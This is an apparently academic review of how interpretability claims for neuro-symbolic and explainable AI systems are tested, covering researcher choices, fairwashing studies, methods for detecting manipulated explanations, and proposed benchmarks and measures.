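The reviewers themselves sometimes argue that systems are interpretable because of their symbolic design. Michel--Delétie and Sarker write that neural models lack transparency but that "symbolic systems do not have this issue", though they later acknowledge that neuro-symbolic systems are not always interpretable. Stan and colleagues list improved interpretability as a clear benefit of symbolic methods because people readily understand rules and concepts. Elsewhere in the review, they warn that symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability. Both reviews are more careful when discussing evaluation than when recommending the approach.

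Michel--Delétie and Sarker's statement that researchers generally assess interpretability themselves comes from their background chapter and describes interpretability research as a whole; it is not based on a count of their 54 papers. It agrees with older complaints by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim about machine learning in general, so self-assessment is not peculiar to neuro-symbolic research. Neither of the two main reviews includes ordinary explainable-AI papers for comparison, so neither can show whether neuro-symbolic researchers test their claims more or less often than others.

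### Why the testing falls to the authors

None of these reviews asked researchers why they did or didn't run a test. They document several conditions that make outside testing difficult, but the effect of those conditions on researchers' behaviour is inferred.

Outsiders have difficulty testing interpretability claims partly because the term has no agreed definition. Michel-Delétie and Sarker report that papers too rarely relate their work even to existing classifications of interpretability, so an outsider has to guess what a claim means. Suppose developers describe a bank's system as interpretable, and an independent team finds that customers can't predict its decisions. The developers can answer that they meant only that every decision comes with a faithful trace. They don't have this problem when they test the system themselves, because they know which claim they meant or can settle on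 one after seeing the results.

The variety of symbolic formats adds to the work of testing interpretability. Outside rule learning, Michel--Délétie and Sarker count 13 papers that use logic, 10 that use graphs and 13 that use something else, such as a special-purpose programming language or symbolic descriptions of objects. The same few lines of code can measure the accuracy of any two classifiers, but interpretability has no such common test. A program that counts the conditions in a rule can't measure a path through a knowledge graph, and neither kind of measure suits a system that explains its prediction by simulating colliding objects. Each new format tends to need a new test, and the format's inventors are best placed to write it. This fits the finding that outsiders need to understand a method in depth before they can judge its explanations.

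Shared tasks could reduce the work if they came with reference explanations. For example, a collection of street scenes might record that the right action is "stop" because there is a pedestrian. Anyone could then compare the reasons different systems gave. The rsbench tasks allow something like this for concepts, but Loesch and colleagues find no accepted set of benchmarks and measures for systems that use knowledge graphs. Stan and colleagues call for benchmarks that combine tasks with formally written knowledge.

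Even good reference explanations would solve only part of the problem, because they record why a car should stop, not why a particular network makes it stop. Outsiders still couldn't test whether the network's explanations are faithful unless the authors released the trained model.

Experiments with people are probably rare largely because they are expensive, although the reviews document only that they are rare. An experimenter needs about 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Comparing a new method with four rivals would take five such groups, or 320 people, and more if the experimenter corrects for making several comparisons. Doctors and other experts would cost more than crowd workers. By contrast, a computer can measure fidelity on 320 test cases in a few seconds. Researchers who build networks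 may also have no training in running experiments with people.

Developers who test their own method get a stronger paper if the experiment confirms their claim. An outside team would have to spend the same resources on a method it didn't invent, and a confirmation may seem too unsurprising to publish.

Authors may also focus on accuracy because journals and conferences reward it. Michel--Delétie and Sarker surveyed papers whose central aim was trustworthiness, and found that a large share claimed the best results so far on their task, while a few others claimed results close to the best. Only five of the surveyed papers appear in the list of user studies. Agiollo and Omicini also observe that most neuro-symbolic studies concentrate on predictive performance or reasoning ability, which they attribute mainly to the difficulty of measuring improvements in interpretability.

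The sample of Stan and colleagues adds some support. Their database search kept only highly ranked journals and conferences, and they found that human-subject studies are scarce, so selective venues regularly publish claims of explainability without them. This doesn't show that these venues are worse than others, since the researchers report the same qualitative conclusions without the ranking filter. It also doesn't show that user studies fail to impress reviewers, but an author who can get a paper accepted without one has little reason to spend months on it.

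Michel--Delétie and Sarker found no neuro-symbolic papers that met their criteria at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. One might expect more pressure to test interpretability claims at a conference devoted to the social effects of AI. FAccT publishes relatively few papers, and the search keywords may have missed some that qualified. If the result is right, researchers who build neuro-symbolic systems and those who study how AI affects people rarely met there in 2021 and 2022.

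Regulation could lead more companies to test their explanations, but it may not change who designs the tests. Stan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for high-risk systems without prescribing the technical means. Their checklist for meeting such duties includes figures for fidelity and coverage, which the company providing the system would normally calculate. Each company would still choose its own measure and test data. The review also finds that only a minority of the studies make an explicit link to policy or risk controls.

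### What the surveys leave open

A claim of interpretability can be true even if nobody has tested it. Some of the models in the 16 rule-learning papers may be as short and clear as the three rules that CORELS learned. The surveys show that readers often lack evidence for the claims, so there is good reason to withhold judgement rather than conclude that the systems are unreadable.

Counting tests also does not measure their quality. A user study that only asked people which explanation they prefer would count as much as one that tested whether they could use the explanation. If researchers left out an experiment because they disliked the result, a survey of published papers would have the same findings as if they had never run it.

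The samples also miss some recent systems. Michel--Delétie and Sarker include nothing published after 2022, and Stan and colleagues searched only up to June 2025. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about the newest hybrids, in which a large language model writes the logical formulas. Evaluation habits may differ for these hybrids because a solver can check part of the work automatically.

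Surveys of papers that introduce new methods can also miss tests that other researchers publish later. For example, Parisini and colleagues studied leakage, and Marconato and colleagues studied reasoning shortcuts, in types of system that others had invented. Such outside testing seems to concentrate on well-known methods that other researchers already use. A system that nobody else adopts will probably never be tested independently, so readers will have only the evidence from the measures, data and examples that its authors chose.

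## How authors' choices can shape the result

Self-assessed interpretability is a claim of interpretability judged only by a method's own authors, with measures or examples they chose. Such a claim is weak evidence even when the authors are honest, because they make many reasonable choices on the way to a result and usually know which result they hope for. Psychologists call the freedom to make these choices "researcher degrees of freedom".

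Suppose a new extraction method and its rival are equally good, and each of five measures favours one or the other by chance. If the measures were independent, the new method would win on at least one of them 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an author who tries all five will usually have a win to report. Even an honest author can do this, because people easily find good reasons to prefer the measure on which their own method did well.

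### Two rule sets that both win

In an invented example, two teams extract rules from the same loan network. Team A produces 6 rules with a fidelity of 88 per cent, and Team B produces 40 rules with a fidelity of 97 per cent. Team A compares sizes and reports that its explanation is 85 per cent shorter. Team B compares fidelity and reports that its rules disagree with the network on 30 applications per 1,000, against 120 for Team A's. Both reports are true, but each team's choice of measure makes its own method appear more interpretable.

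Combining the two numbers into one score doesn't settle whether A or B is better. One could subtract a fixed penalty per rule from the fidelity, much as CORELS does with accuracy. With a penalty of 0.01, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.57. With a penalty of 0.001, A scores 0.874 and B scores 0.93. The ranking flips at a penalty of about 0.0026, and nothing about loans determines whether the penalty should be above or below that value.

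Neither score measures whether people understand the rules, and only an experiment could determine that. Loan officers might learn A in a minute and then be confidently wrong about the 120 applications it misdescribes. They might find B unusable, or they might use it well because each application falls under one short, familiar rule.

### The measure and the data

Researchers rarely test the measures they use to evaluate explanations. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that a measure is usually justified by how reasonable its definition sounds, without being tried on a case with a known answer. The paper tests several measures on 13 datasets, checking how often each ranks an intact explanation above a deliberately degraded one. Two of them capture only how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and an entirely wrong explanation can do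 that too. A count of rules has the same weakness. The paper also reports that its own new measure is no better than the best existing one, which would have been hard to discover without a known answer.

In experiments with people, the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite research in which people working with an AI system could decide faster but less accurately when it gave explanations. An author who measured only speed would report that the explanations helped.

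Authors also choose the data on which they compute fidelity. A test set from busy traffic makes the rule for the brake-light car look more faithful than it is, which a test set with empty roads would reveal. Results can change even when authors draw a new random sample from the same source. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined scores for automatically written descriptions of the features inside language models. With one measure, the feature rankings were less consistent across repeated random draws of the test data than chance would produce. Even the most stable measure gave rather inconsistent rankings when the draw or the collection of texts changed.

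Authors can inflate some scores directly. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites researchers who found ways to raise two scores, "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", without changing the model's predictions or the explanations. Comprehensiveness is measured by deleting the supposedly important words, and sufficiency by keeping only those words. These studies concern networks without a symbolic layer, but tests of neuro-symbolic systems that rely on similar scores would presumably have the same problem.

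### Baselines, examples, names and participants

Authors choose the baseline their method is compared with, and a poor choice can hide a complete failure. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and uses no information about the network. Comparing a new saliency method only with older ones would not have revealed this. A similar check for extracted rules would be to show people rules from an untrained network. If they find those rules equally convincing, their ratings provide little evidence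 about the trained one.

Authors choose which examples to print, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting results by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. If a system gives a sensible trace for 60 per cent of its decisions, three traces picked at random will all be sensible only about 22 per cent of the time, but an author who looks through 20 will find about a dozen good ones to choose from. A striking example can also be atypical. For instance, a unit in a network might respond to images of random noise, yet a program that constructs its "ideal" image may produce a plain grey square. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where a printed example falls among all the others.

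A name can lead readers to believe more than the evidence supports. A network trained on text contained a unit that seemed to track whether a passage was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Leavitt and Morcos report that other researchers later disabled the unit, with minimal effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. The name described when the unit was active, but readers could easily take it to mean that the network depended on that unit. Researchers who build hybrid systems have similar freedom if they name symbols after training. If an output responds equally to pedestrians and cyclists, the less accurate name "pedestrian" makes a rule look better than "pedestrian or cyclist" does.

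The choice of participants also matters. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite a finding that explanations can help novices work with an AI system without necessarily helping experts. A study that recruits only novices could therefore make a system intended for doctors seem helpful, even if doctors would gain nothing from it.

### Claims that no result could refute

Some interpretability claims are so vague that the choice of test doesn't matter. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this with the claim that units that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves, are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this claim, because nobody has said what we would observe if it were false.

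They then improve the claim in stages. They first predict that if these units matter, researchers should find some of them. This prediction could fail, but confirming it proves little because some such units may appear by chance. A better prediction is that disabling the units will reduce accuracy. The strongest is that disabling a unit will reduce accuracy on images that contain the feature, in proportion to how selective the unit was. With this last version, they also state a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on features spread across many units. If that is true, disabling the combined pattern should do more damage.

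"Our system is interpretable because it reasons with rules" is a very weak claim. A much stronger one would be that people who study rule set A for five minutes will predict the network's decisions on new applications at least 10 percentage points more accurately than people who study solved examples. A suitable rival hypothesis is that any list of plausible rules would help as much. Researchers could test this by giving a third group rules from an untrained network, and the published results could contradict either prediction.

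A more recent paper, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), finds that methods which intervene on a network come closer to this standard. It adds that a properly refutable claim also needs clear criteria for success or failure, which current methods often lack. If the authors set those criteria after seeing the results, the claim again cannot be refuted.

### Rule lists that made unfair models look fair

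Researchers have tested how far this freedom reaches when someone abuses it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company whose unfair model has prompted complaints. The company must explain its decisions, and it searches for rules that match the model but look fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

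unfairness = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|.

Here ŷ is the prediction and s is the group, such as men or women. Their program, LaundryML, is a modified version of CORELS that looks for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model differ, β sets how much fairness counts, and λ is the penalty per rule. The researchers tried 12 settings with 50 rule lists each. Of these 600 lists, they kept those that were at most half as unfair as the model and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

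They did this for two random forests, models that combine many decision trees. One used US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and it favoured men. The other used criminal records from Florida to predict reoffending, and its predictions differed by race.

| Dataset | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
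| ProPublica Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The income result is worrying because many readers would accept a fidelity of 90.8 per cent. The recidivism rules are much less convincing, since their predictions differ from the model's for about one person in four.

Explanations of single decisions were easier to manipulate, probably because they have only one decision to match. The researchers examined 2,634 women in the income data who had received a negative prediction and whose comparison group of similar people showed some unfairness. With the strongest fairness setting, they found a rule list for each woman that gave the same decision as the model and had no measurable unfairness among similar people.

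Rules can have high fidelity to a network and still make it look much fairer than it is. Suppose the bank's 1,000 applications come from 500 women and 500 men, and 40 of the 50 rejections went to women. The network approves 92 per cent of women and 98 per cent of men, so its unfairness is 0.06. The rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95 per cent, but its unfairness is 0. With two groups of equal size, rules with 95 per cent fidelity can understate the network's gap by up to 10 percentage points, twice the rate of disagreement.

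In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues extended the experiment to four datasets, four kinds of model and three kinds of explanation, including rule lists. Their main figures are for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. Explanations less than half as unfair as the models kept a fidelity above 92 per cent on Adult Income, 96 per cent on bank marketing, 81 per cent on COMPAS and 90 per cent on credit default. The credit default figure is less alarming than it looks, because those models had little unfairness to hide, with scores of only 0.01 to 0.04. The COMPAS models had the highest unfairness scores, up to 0.31, and the explanations that halved them had the lowest fidelity.

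The manipulated explanations did about as well on people outside the group they were built for, so an auditor could not rely on exposing them by testing them on new people. They often matched other models too. One explanation built for a neural network on the income data agreed with it 95 per cent of the time, and with three other kinds of model 93 to 95 per cent of the time. That explanation may not have hidden much unfairness, since its own was capped at 0.05 and the network's was about 0.06. Even so, Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that neither fidelity nor a change in fidelity reliably reveals manipulation.

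### How misleading rules changed people's trust

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such explanations persuade people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant should play a part in bail decisions. The students objected most to using race and gender, and were most in favor of using past jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that used race and gender against the students' wishes and ignored the two facts they wanted it to use. The model was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it to students directly. They also produced three rule-based explanations of it, and randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one explanation. Each student said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

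| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people. The difference between 9.1 and 88 per cent is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently did little to protect them.

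The misleading rules could match the model so well because other facts about a defendant correlate with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even with perfect fidelity. If two features always have the same value, a rule that uses the acceptable one will agree with a model that uses the forbidden one in every case.

A paper that reported only the third explanation could have presented readable rules, 98.2 per cent fidelity and the trust of 88 per cent of people with some legal training as excellent results. They look alarming only because a separate group saw the model itself, and authors decide whether to include such a group.

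Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well asking for different explanations protects users.

### Detecting a manipulated explanation

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for detecting fairwashing, which compares the mistakes an explanation makes for different groups. If rules hide a model's discrimination against women, they must usually approve too many women the model rejected or reject too many men it approved. An honest explanation should make similar mistakes for both groups.

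They also prove that some difference in unfairness between a model and its explanation is unavoidable. Suppose the rules used to explain a model approve 95 per cent of the people the model approved and 5 per cent of those it rejected, in both groups. The gap between the groups' approval rates then shrinks by a factor of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so a gap of 0.20 in the model becomes 0.18 in the rules. An explanation that looks slightly fairer than its model therefore does not prove dishonesty.

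The detector separated honest from manipulated explanations on three datasets. When Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the explanations still showed gaps of more than 10 percentage points, so they no longer looked fair. However, comparing rates of mistakes would miss the rule "approve everyone", which hides all of the unfairness. It wrongly approves every rejected applicant in both groups, so the rates are equal. Reporting fidelity separately for rejections would reveal the problem.

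Other researchers look for measures that give manipulated explanations low scores. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an earlier attack in which discriminatory models are built so that two popular explanation tools show the discriminatory feature as unimportant. The paper's proposed measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. This is a good test because the correct explanation was known, but it covers only one attack, and the researchers who ran it also invented AXE.

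Cherry-picking an explanation is harder to detect than giving a false one, because every candidate may be valid. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a model to decide differently. In its example, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns 25,000 euros. The bank would accept her if she were a man and earned 28,000 euros, or if she were a year older, had a permanent job and earned 26,000 euros.

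The first explanation changes two facts and the second changes three, so the first is better if explanations are ranked by number of changes. The second is slightly better by a standard measure of distance, where it scores 1.025 against 1.044 and lower is better. A bank that wants to hide the role of gender can look at both, give the customer the second, and then say that it ranks explanations by distance.

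Hinns and colleagues also tried this kind of selection on the income data. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but one who checked the first hundred would have found eight suspicious explanations. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 43 per cent of the time. The search method also makes such selection harder to detect, because it stops at the first valid explanation it finds, which may not be the best. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, explanations that could not use sensitive features changed fewer facts on average than those that could use any feature. Hinns and colleagues explain that the restriction can steer the search away from pointless changes.

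Authors can also engage in *X-hacking*, which means choosing, among models of similar accuracy, one whose explanation supports a preferred conclusion. *X Hacking* (2024) demonstrated this with ordinary software that trains many models automatically. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, compared two such packages, H2O and AutoGluon, on 28 datasets. Explanations were much less stable across H2O's models than across AutoGluon's, so H2O leaves more room for X-hacking.

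An honest author who tries several settings and keeps the most appealing rules is doing a milder version of the search that a company facing a lawsuit might do. Readers of the paper can't tell how many other candidates the author left out. None of this shows that researchers who build neuro-symbolic systems manipulate their results, and most of them lack such a company's motive to do so.

### Why accuracy is easier to recheck

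A fair objection is that authors also test the accuracy of their own methods, and nobody dismisses accuracy figures for that reason. Usually only the inventors of a new method have a working copy at first, so they have to run the first test. They also have plenty of freedom in accuracy tests, for example in choosing datasets or in tuning their own method more carefully than its rivals.

Outsiders can recheck more of an accuracy claim than of an interpretability claim. When a shared test set has known answers and an agreed score, anyone with the system's predictions can recalculate its accuracy and must get the same number. Outsiders can also properly run a competing system that the original paper neglected and publish its score on the same data. An inflated accuracy claim may still survive for a while, but people can use these checks to correct it.

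Interpretability claims often lack both shared data and an agreed score. If the teams behind rule sets A and B disagreed about accuracy, they could settle it by counting correct answers on the same applications. On interpretability, they accept each other's numbers but still disagree about which number matters. An outsider would need the network as well as the rules to check their fidelity figures, and new participants to check a claim about understanding. It is reasonable for teams to begin by testing their own claims about either accuracy or interpretability, but the interpretability claims are much less likely to be tested by anyone else.

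### Checks that would help most

The easiest improvement is to release the complete rules, the code and the trained network. With the rules alone, outsiders can count conditions however they prefer and try the rules on people. With the network, they can also measure fidelity on data the authors never used, such as images of empty roads. Aïvodji and colleagues released the code for LaundryML, so anyone can repeat their experiments. But as Hinns and colleagues point out, released code doesn't show the runs and settings that authors tried and left out.

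Authors can address that gap by publishing the measure, the test data, the baseline and the rule for choosing examples before they see any results. The teams behind A and B would then have to state their penalty per rule before extracting anything. Ai and colleagues did this for the main analysis of their circuit experiment, so readers can tell that analysis apart from the more favourable subgroup results. Authors could still plan a measure that suits their method, but they could no longer switch measures after a poor result.

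Independent replication is the strongest of these checks because someone else makes the choices. Researchers discovered the weakness of saliency maps this way. Some of the critics then designed improved methods, but Leavitt and Morcos note that later studies found significant limitations in those too. Rerunning the original code on the same data would mostly reproduce the authors' choices along with their numbers. A useful replication therefore changes at least the test data and the baseline. For a claim about understanding, it also recruits different people.

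## Proposals for common measures, benchmarks and reporting

A team that repeats a study with new data and participants can compare its result with the original only if both teams measured the same thing. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed common measures, shared tasks, reporting rules and automatic substitutes for human readers. The main test of each proposal is whether an outsider could use it to tell which of two systems is more interpretable.

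### Many narrow measures instead of one

Agiollo and Omicini start from the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include transparency and accountability, and restate each one for neuro-symbolic systems. They consider a single general measure almost impossible, because AI systems differ too much and ideas such as bias are hard to define. They propose a broad set of specialised measures, each giving one number for one problem. Users could weight and combine the numbers to suit their situation.

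Some of the proposed measures apply only to systems with symbols. One is the share of injected rules that a network has absorbed. Another compares the results of injecting two differently worded rules that mean the same thing, such as "if there is a red light, stop" and "if the car goes, there is no red light". One proposal for accountability is to change the inputs slightly and record how much the explanations change. An outsider could do this with any system that produces explanations, but a system that gave the same empty explanation for every input would get a perfect score.

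Combining the numbers into one score brings back the problem of rule sets A and B, whose ranking depended on the penalty per rule. The weights would be less arbitrary if they came from the hospital or bank that will use the system. The hospital or bank can apply its own weights only if authors publish the separate numbers as well as any total.

### Measuring what the symbols add

For transparency, Agiollo and Omicini want to measure the gain that a neuro-symbolic system achieves over its purely neural parts. They give no formula, but the simplest version would be

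gain = Q(hybrid) − Q(network alone),

where Q is the quality of the explanations according to some measure.

The plain network has no explanation of its own, so someone has to choose one for it. Suppose Q is fidelity and the hybrid's rules match its decisions perfectly. The gain is 5 percentage points if a good extraction algorithm reaches 95 per cent on the plain network, but 30 points if a poor one reaches 70 per cent. Developers could therefore make their hybrid look better by choosing a poor algorithm for the network. The two explanations may also cover different parts of the decision, because a hybrid's rules begin at the concepts, while extracted rules may begin at the raw inputs.

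An experiment with people also needs a control condition in which they see no explanations. In an invented example, people predict a hybrid's decisions correctly 85 per cent of the time with its explanations and 75 per cent without them. For a plain network, the figures are 75 and 60 per cent. The hybrid is 10 percentage points ahead with explanations, but it was already 15 points ahead without them. Its explanations improved people's accuracy by 10 points, compared with 15 for the network's.

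The two systems being compared should also be equally good at the task. Agiollo and Omicini describe existing efficiency measures that compare the energy or data two systems need to reach the same performance. A transparency measure could likewise compare explanations at equal accuracy. Agiollo and Omicini also want it to include the computation needed to produce an explanation.

Gains in transparency can't be used to rank two hybrids, even when they are measured carefully, because each hybrid has its own baseline. A hybrid that gains 20 points over a very opaque network may still be harder to understand than one that gains 5 points over a simple network. In discussing how to measure fairness, Agiollo and Omicini call a plain before-and-after difference "over-simplistic" because it doesn't show which part of the system caused the change. The same objection applies to their proposal for transparency.

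### A shared task with known rules

In a 2023 position paper, Ott, Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that researchers often build datasets to suit their own systems, so different systems are rarely tested on the same data. They define one task formally as an example of a better approach. In this task, a system predicts which of several labels apply to an input, such as an image, and every correct answer satisfies a known logical formula. For a self-driving car, the labels could be "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop", and the formula would make "stop" true exactly when at least one of the other two is true.

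They suggest three measures. Collective accuracy is the share of inputs for which every label is right. This is demanding because a system that gets each of ten labels right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. Semantic consistency is the share of predictions that satisfy the formula. The third, network size, is a control to avoid crediting the rules with an improvement that came from a larger network.

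The car that reports pedestrians as red lights would have a semantic consistency of 100 per cent on the 1,000 street images, because its labels always fit the formula. Its collective accuracy would be 85 per cent, since it gets at least one label wrong in each of the 150 images with a pedestrian. An outsider could compare two cars this way and learn whether their symbols are correct. The paper proposes no measure of whether people can use the explanations.

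Ott and colleagues also find that datasets with complicated images tend to have simple rules, and vice versa. One exception is a collection of traffic videos whose labels must satisfy a rich set of constraints. More datasets of this kind would help, because a system that does well on simple images, such as those in some rsbench tasks, may do badly on footage of real streets.

Stan and colleagues call for knowledge-based benchmarks that also include tasks for users and auditors. Renkhoff and colleagues found that existing methods are only partly sufficient even for testing the neural and symbolic parts separately, and they call for testing frameworks designed for neuro-symbolic AI.

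### What authors should report

Stan and colleagues also recommend that researchers report faithfulness and constraint satisfaction alongside accuracy in each paper, and state exactly which symbolic assumptions they made and what they injected during training. For high-stakes uses, Stan and colleagues recommend user studies or a test procedure designed around auditors.

The review also lists minimum checks for each family of systems. For extracted rules, these include fidelity, size and whether they stay stable when inputs change slightly. For injected rules, authors should report how often the system violates each constraint and how often the constraint applies. For hybrids, they should check whether each trace follows the rules, how many decisions have a trace, and how reliably the network turns inputs into symbols.

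Reporting only the violation rate across all test images can make a dangerous car look safe if the constraint rarely applies. If only 20 of 1,000 images show a red light and the car runs the light in 5 of them, it breaks the constraint in 0.5 per cent of all images but in 25 per cent of those where the constraint applies.

These checks would make papers more informative, but they don't provide a common measure across families. A bank choosing between a network with extracted rules and a hybrid would get a fidelity figure for the first and a trace-validity figure for the second, with no way to convert one into the other. Even within one family, the review doesn't specify test data or target values.

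Experimenters could compare any two systems by, for example, planting the same number of faults in each and asking auditors to find them. Stan and colleagues recommend human or auditor studies only for high-stakes uses. This is understandable given the cost, but it leaves most published systems without comparable results.

### Twelve properties and two toolkits

General research on explainable AI has produced broader lists. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, and one in five reported an evaluation with users. The review divides explanation quality into twelve properties. The table paraphrases them and adds a possible test of each for rule-based explanations.

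| Property | Question | Possible test for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it reflect how the model works? | Intervene on concepts and rules |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it describe? | Measure fidelity and coverage |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Repeat the extraction |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Change inputs slightly and compare the rules |
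| Contrastivity | Does it distinguish this outcome from others? | Compare the reasons for approvals and rejections |
| Covariate complexity | How complicated are the features it uses? | Ask readers what each condition means |
| Compactness | How long is it? | Count rules, conditions and concepts |
| Composition | Is it well presented? | Compare tables, trees and text |
| Confidence | Does it give accurate probabilities? | Compare them with actual results |
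| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? | Test it on the intended users' tasks |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already believe? | Collect ratings of plausibility |
| Controllability | Can users interact with it or change it? | Let users edit a rule and check the effect |

All twelve properties can apply to rules, so the list could serve as a common vocabulary. The list alone isn't enough to rank two systems, because there are several ways to measure each property and the properties can conflict. For example, a faithful explanation of a strange decision should score high on correctness and low on coherence.

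Editing tasks are a promising way to test interpretability claims. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that turns trained networks into programs, and claims that people can explain and edit these programs. Independent evaluators could test such a claim by asking people to change a program's behaviour in a specified way and counting how many succeed.

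Software toolkits go further than the list by standardizing the calculations. *Quantus*, by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), implements more than 30 measures. *OpenXAI*, by Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues (2022), combines measures with datasets, trained models and public leaderboards, so it comes much closer to providing what an outsider needs for a comparison.

Both toolkits were built mainly for feature scores, which rate how important each input is. A rule can be converted into scores by giving 1 to every feature it mentions and 0 to the rest, but the scores don't show how the rule combines its conditions. "Reject if the applicant missed a payment and earns under 30,000" gets the same scores as "reject if the applicant missed a payment or earns under 30,000", although the two rules treat many applicants differently.

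Some ideas in the toolkits also work for explanations without scores. Testers can change an input slightly and see whether a different rule applies, or replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the extracted rules change. Localisation measures are among those that fit badly, because they check whether the highest scores fall on the right part of an image, and a rule about "red light" doesn't highlight any part. *OpenXAI* also compares scores with the known weights of a simple model. Testing rules this way would require a different reference, such as the program that generated the data.

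### Language models as substitute readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced human readers with GPT-4. A policy is a method for choosing actions, and a programmatic policy is one written as a program. One copy of the model describes a program in ordinary English. A second copy receives the description, but not the program, and tries to rebuild it. A third checks that the description contains no programming jargon, since the first could otherwise dictate the code line by line. The score for n programs is

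LINT = (1/n) Σ B(πᵢ, πᵢ′),

where πᵢ is an original program, πᵢ′ is the rebuilt one, and B measures how similarly they behave. The second model gets five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts.

The researchers tested the score on ten simple tasks, such as calculating factorials, by comparing ordinary programs with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. All the ordinary programs scored 1 and all the contest entries scored 0. The two groups are very easy to tell apart, however, and a model that recognises a factorial program can rebuild it from the word "factorial" alone.

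A harder test used 20 automatically written programs for playing MicroRTS, a strategy game. The researchers made the programs less readable by adding useless lines. Rebuilt versions of the unaltered programs chose the same action as the originals in about 94 per cent of game situations. The figure fell to 87 per cent with 10 added lines and 73 per cent with 23. For ten programs written by people, the corresponding figures were 98, 92 and 85 per cent.

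The descriptions of the heavily padded programs scored 73 per cent, no better than another program picked at random from the same 20, which also agreed with the original 73 per cent of the time. On a scale from 0 for a random program to 1 for perfect agreement, the three scores would be about 0.78, 0.50 and 0. Anyone who publishes such a score should include this baseline.

The padding made the programs longer, so counting lines would have ranked the MicroRTS programs in the same order. The contest entries are better evidence that the score measures more than length, because unreadable code can be very short. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, the unreadable version is 4 lines long and the ordinary version is 13.

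Similar behaviour can also hide a misunderstanding. One original policy gave top priority to training workers. The rebuilt version left out that priority but behaved identically, because early in the game the player had too few resources to do anything else. If the game had started with more resources, the two programs might have played differently.

No people took part, and Bashir and colleagues write that user studies should remain the gold standard. They also warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than a beginner does, or less about an unusual programming language than its users do. Unlike ratings, the method does test whether a description is usable. But in the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, language models gave high ratings to explanations that didn't help people learn, which is a reason for caution.

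An outsider could use the score to compare two programs written in the same language for the same game. The score would be less useful for judging a hybrid system that uses a camera, because MicroRTS gives its programs correct symbols, so they don't have to work them out from images.

### Running time and file size

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses even simpler substitutes. The researchers trained about 40,000 small policies, including decision trees, weighted sums and small neural networks, to imitate larger networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. They rewrote the small policies as plain Python programs that carry out one basic operation after another, then measured how long each took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied.

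The two measures correspond to Lipton's two versions of simulatability. Running time represents the work of following one decision, and file size represents the work of reading the whole model. Rewriting the programs mattered because, in their original form, policies of the same type got almost the same values even when one had far more parameters than another.

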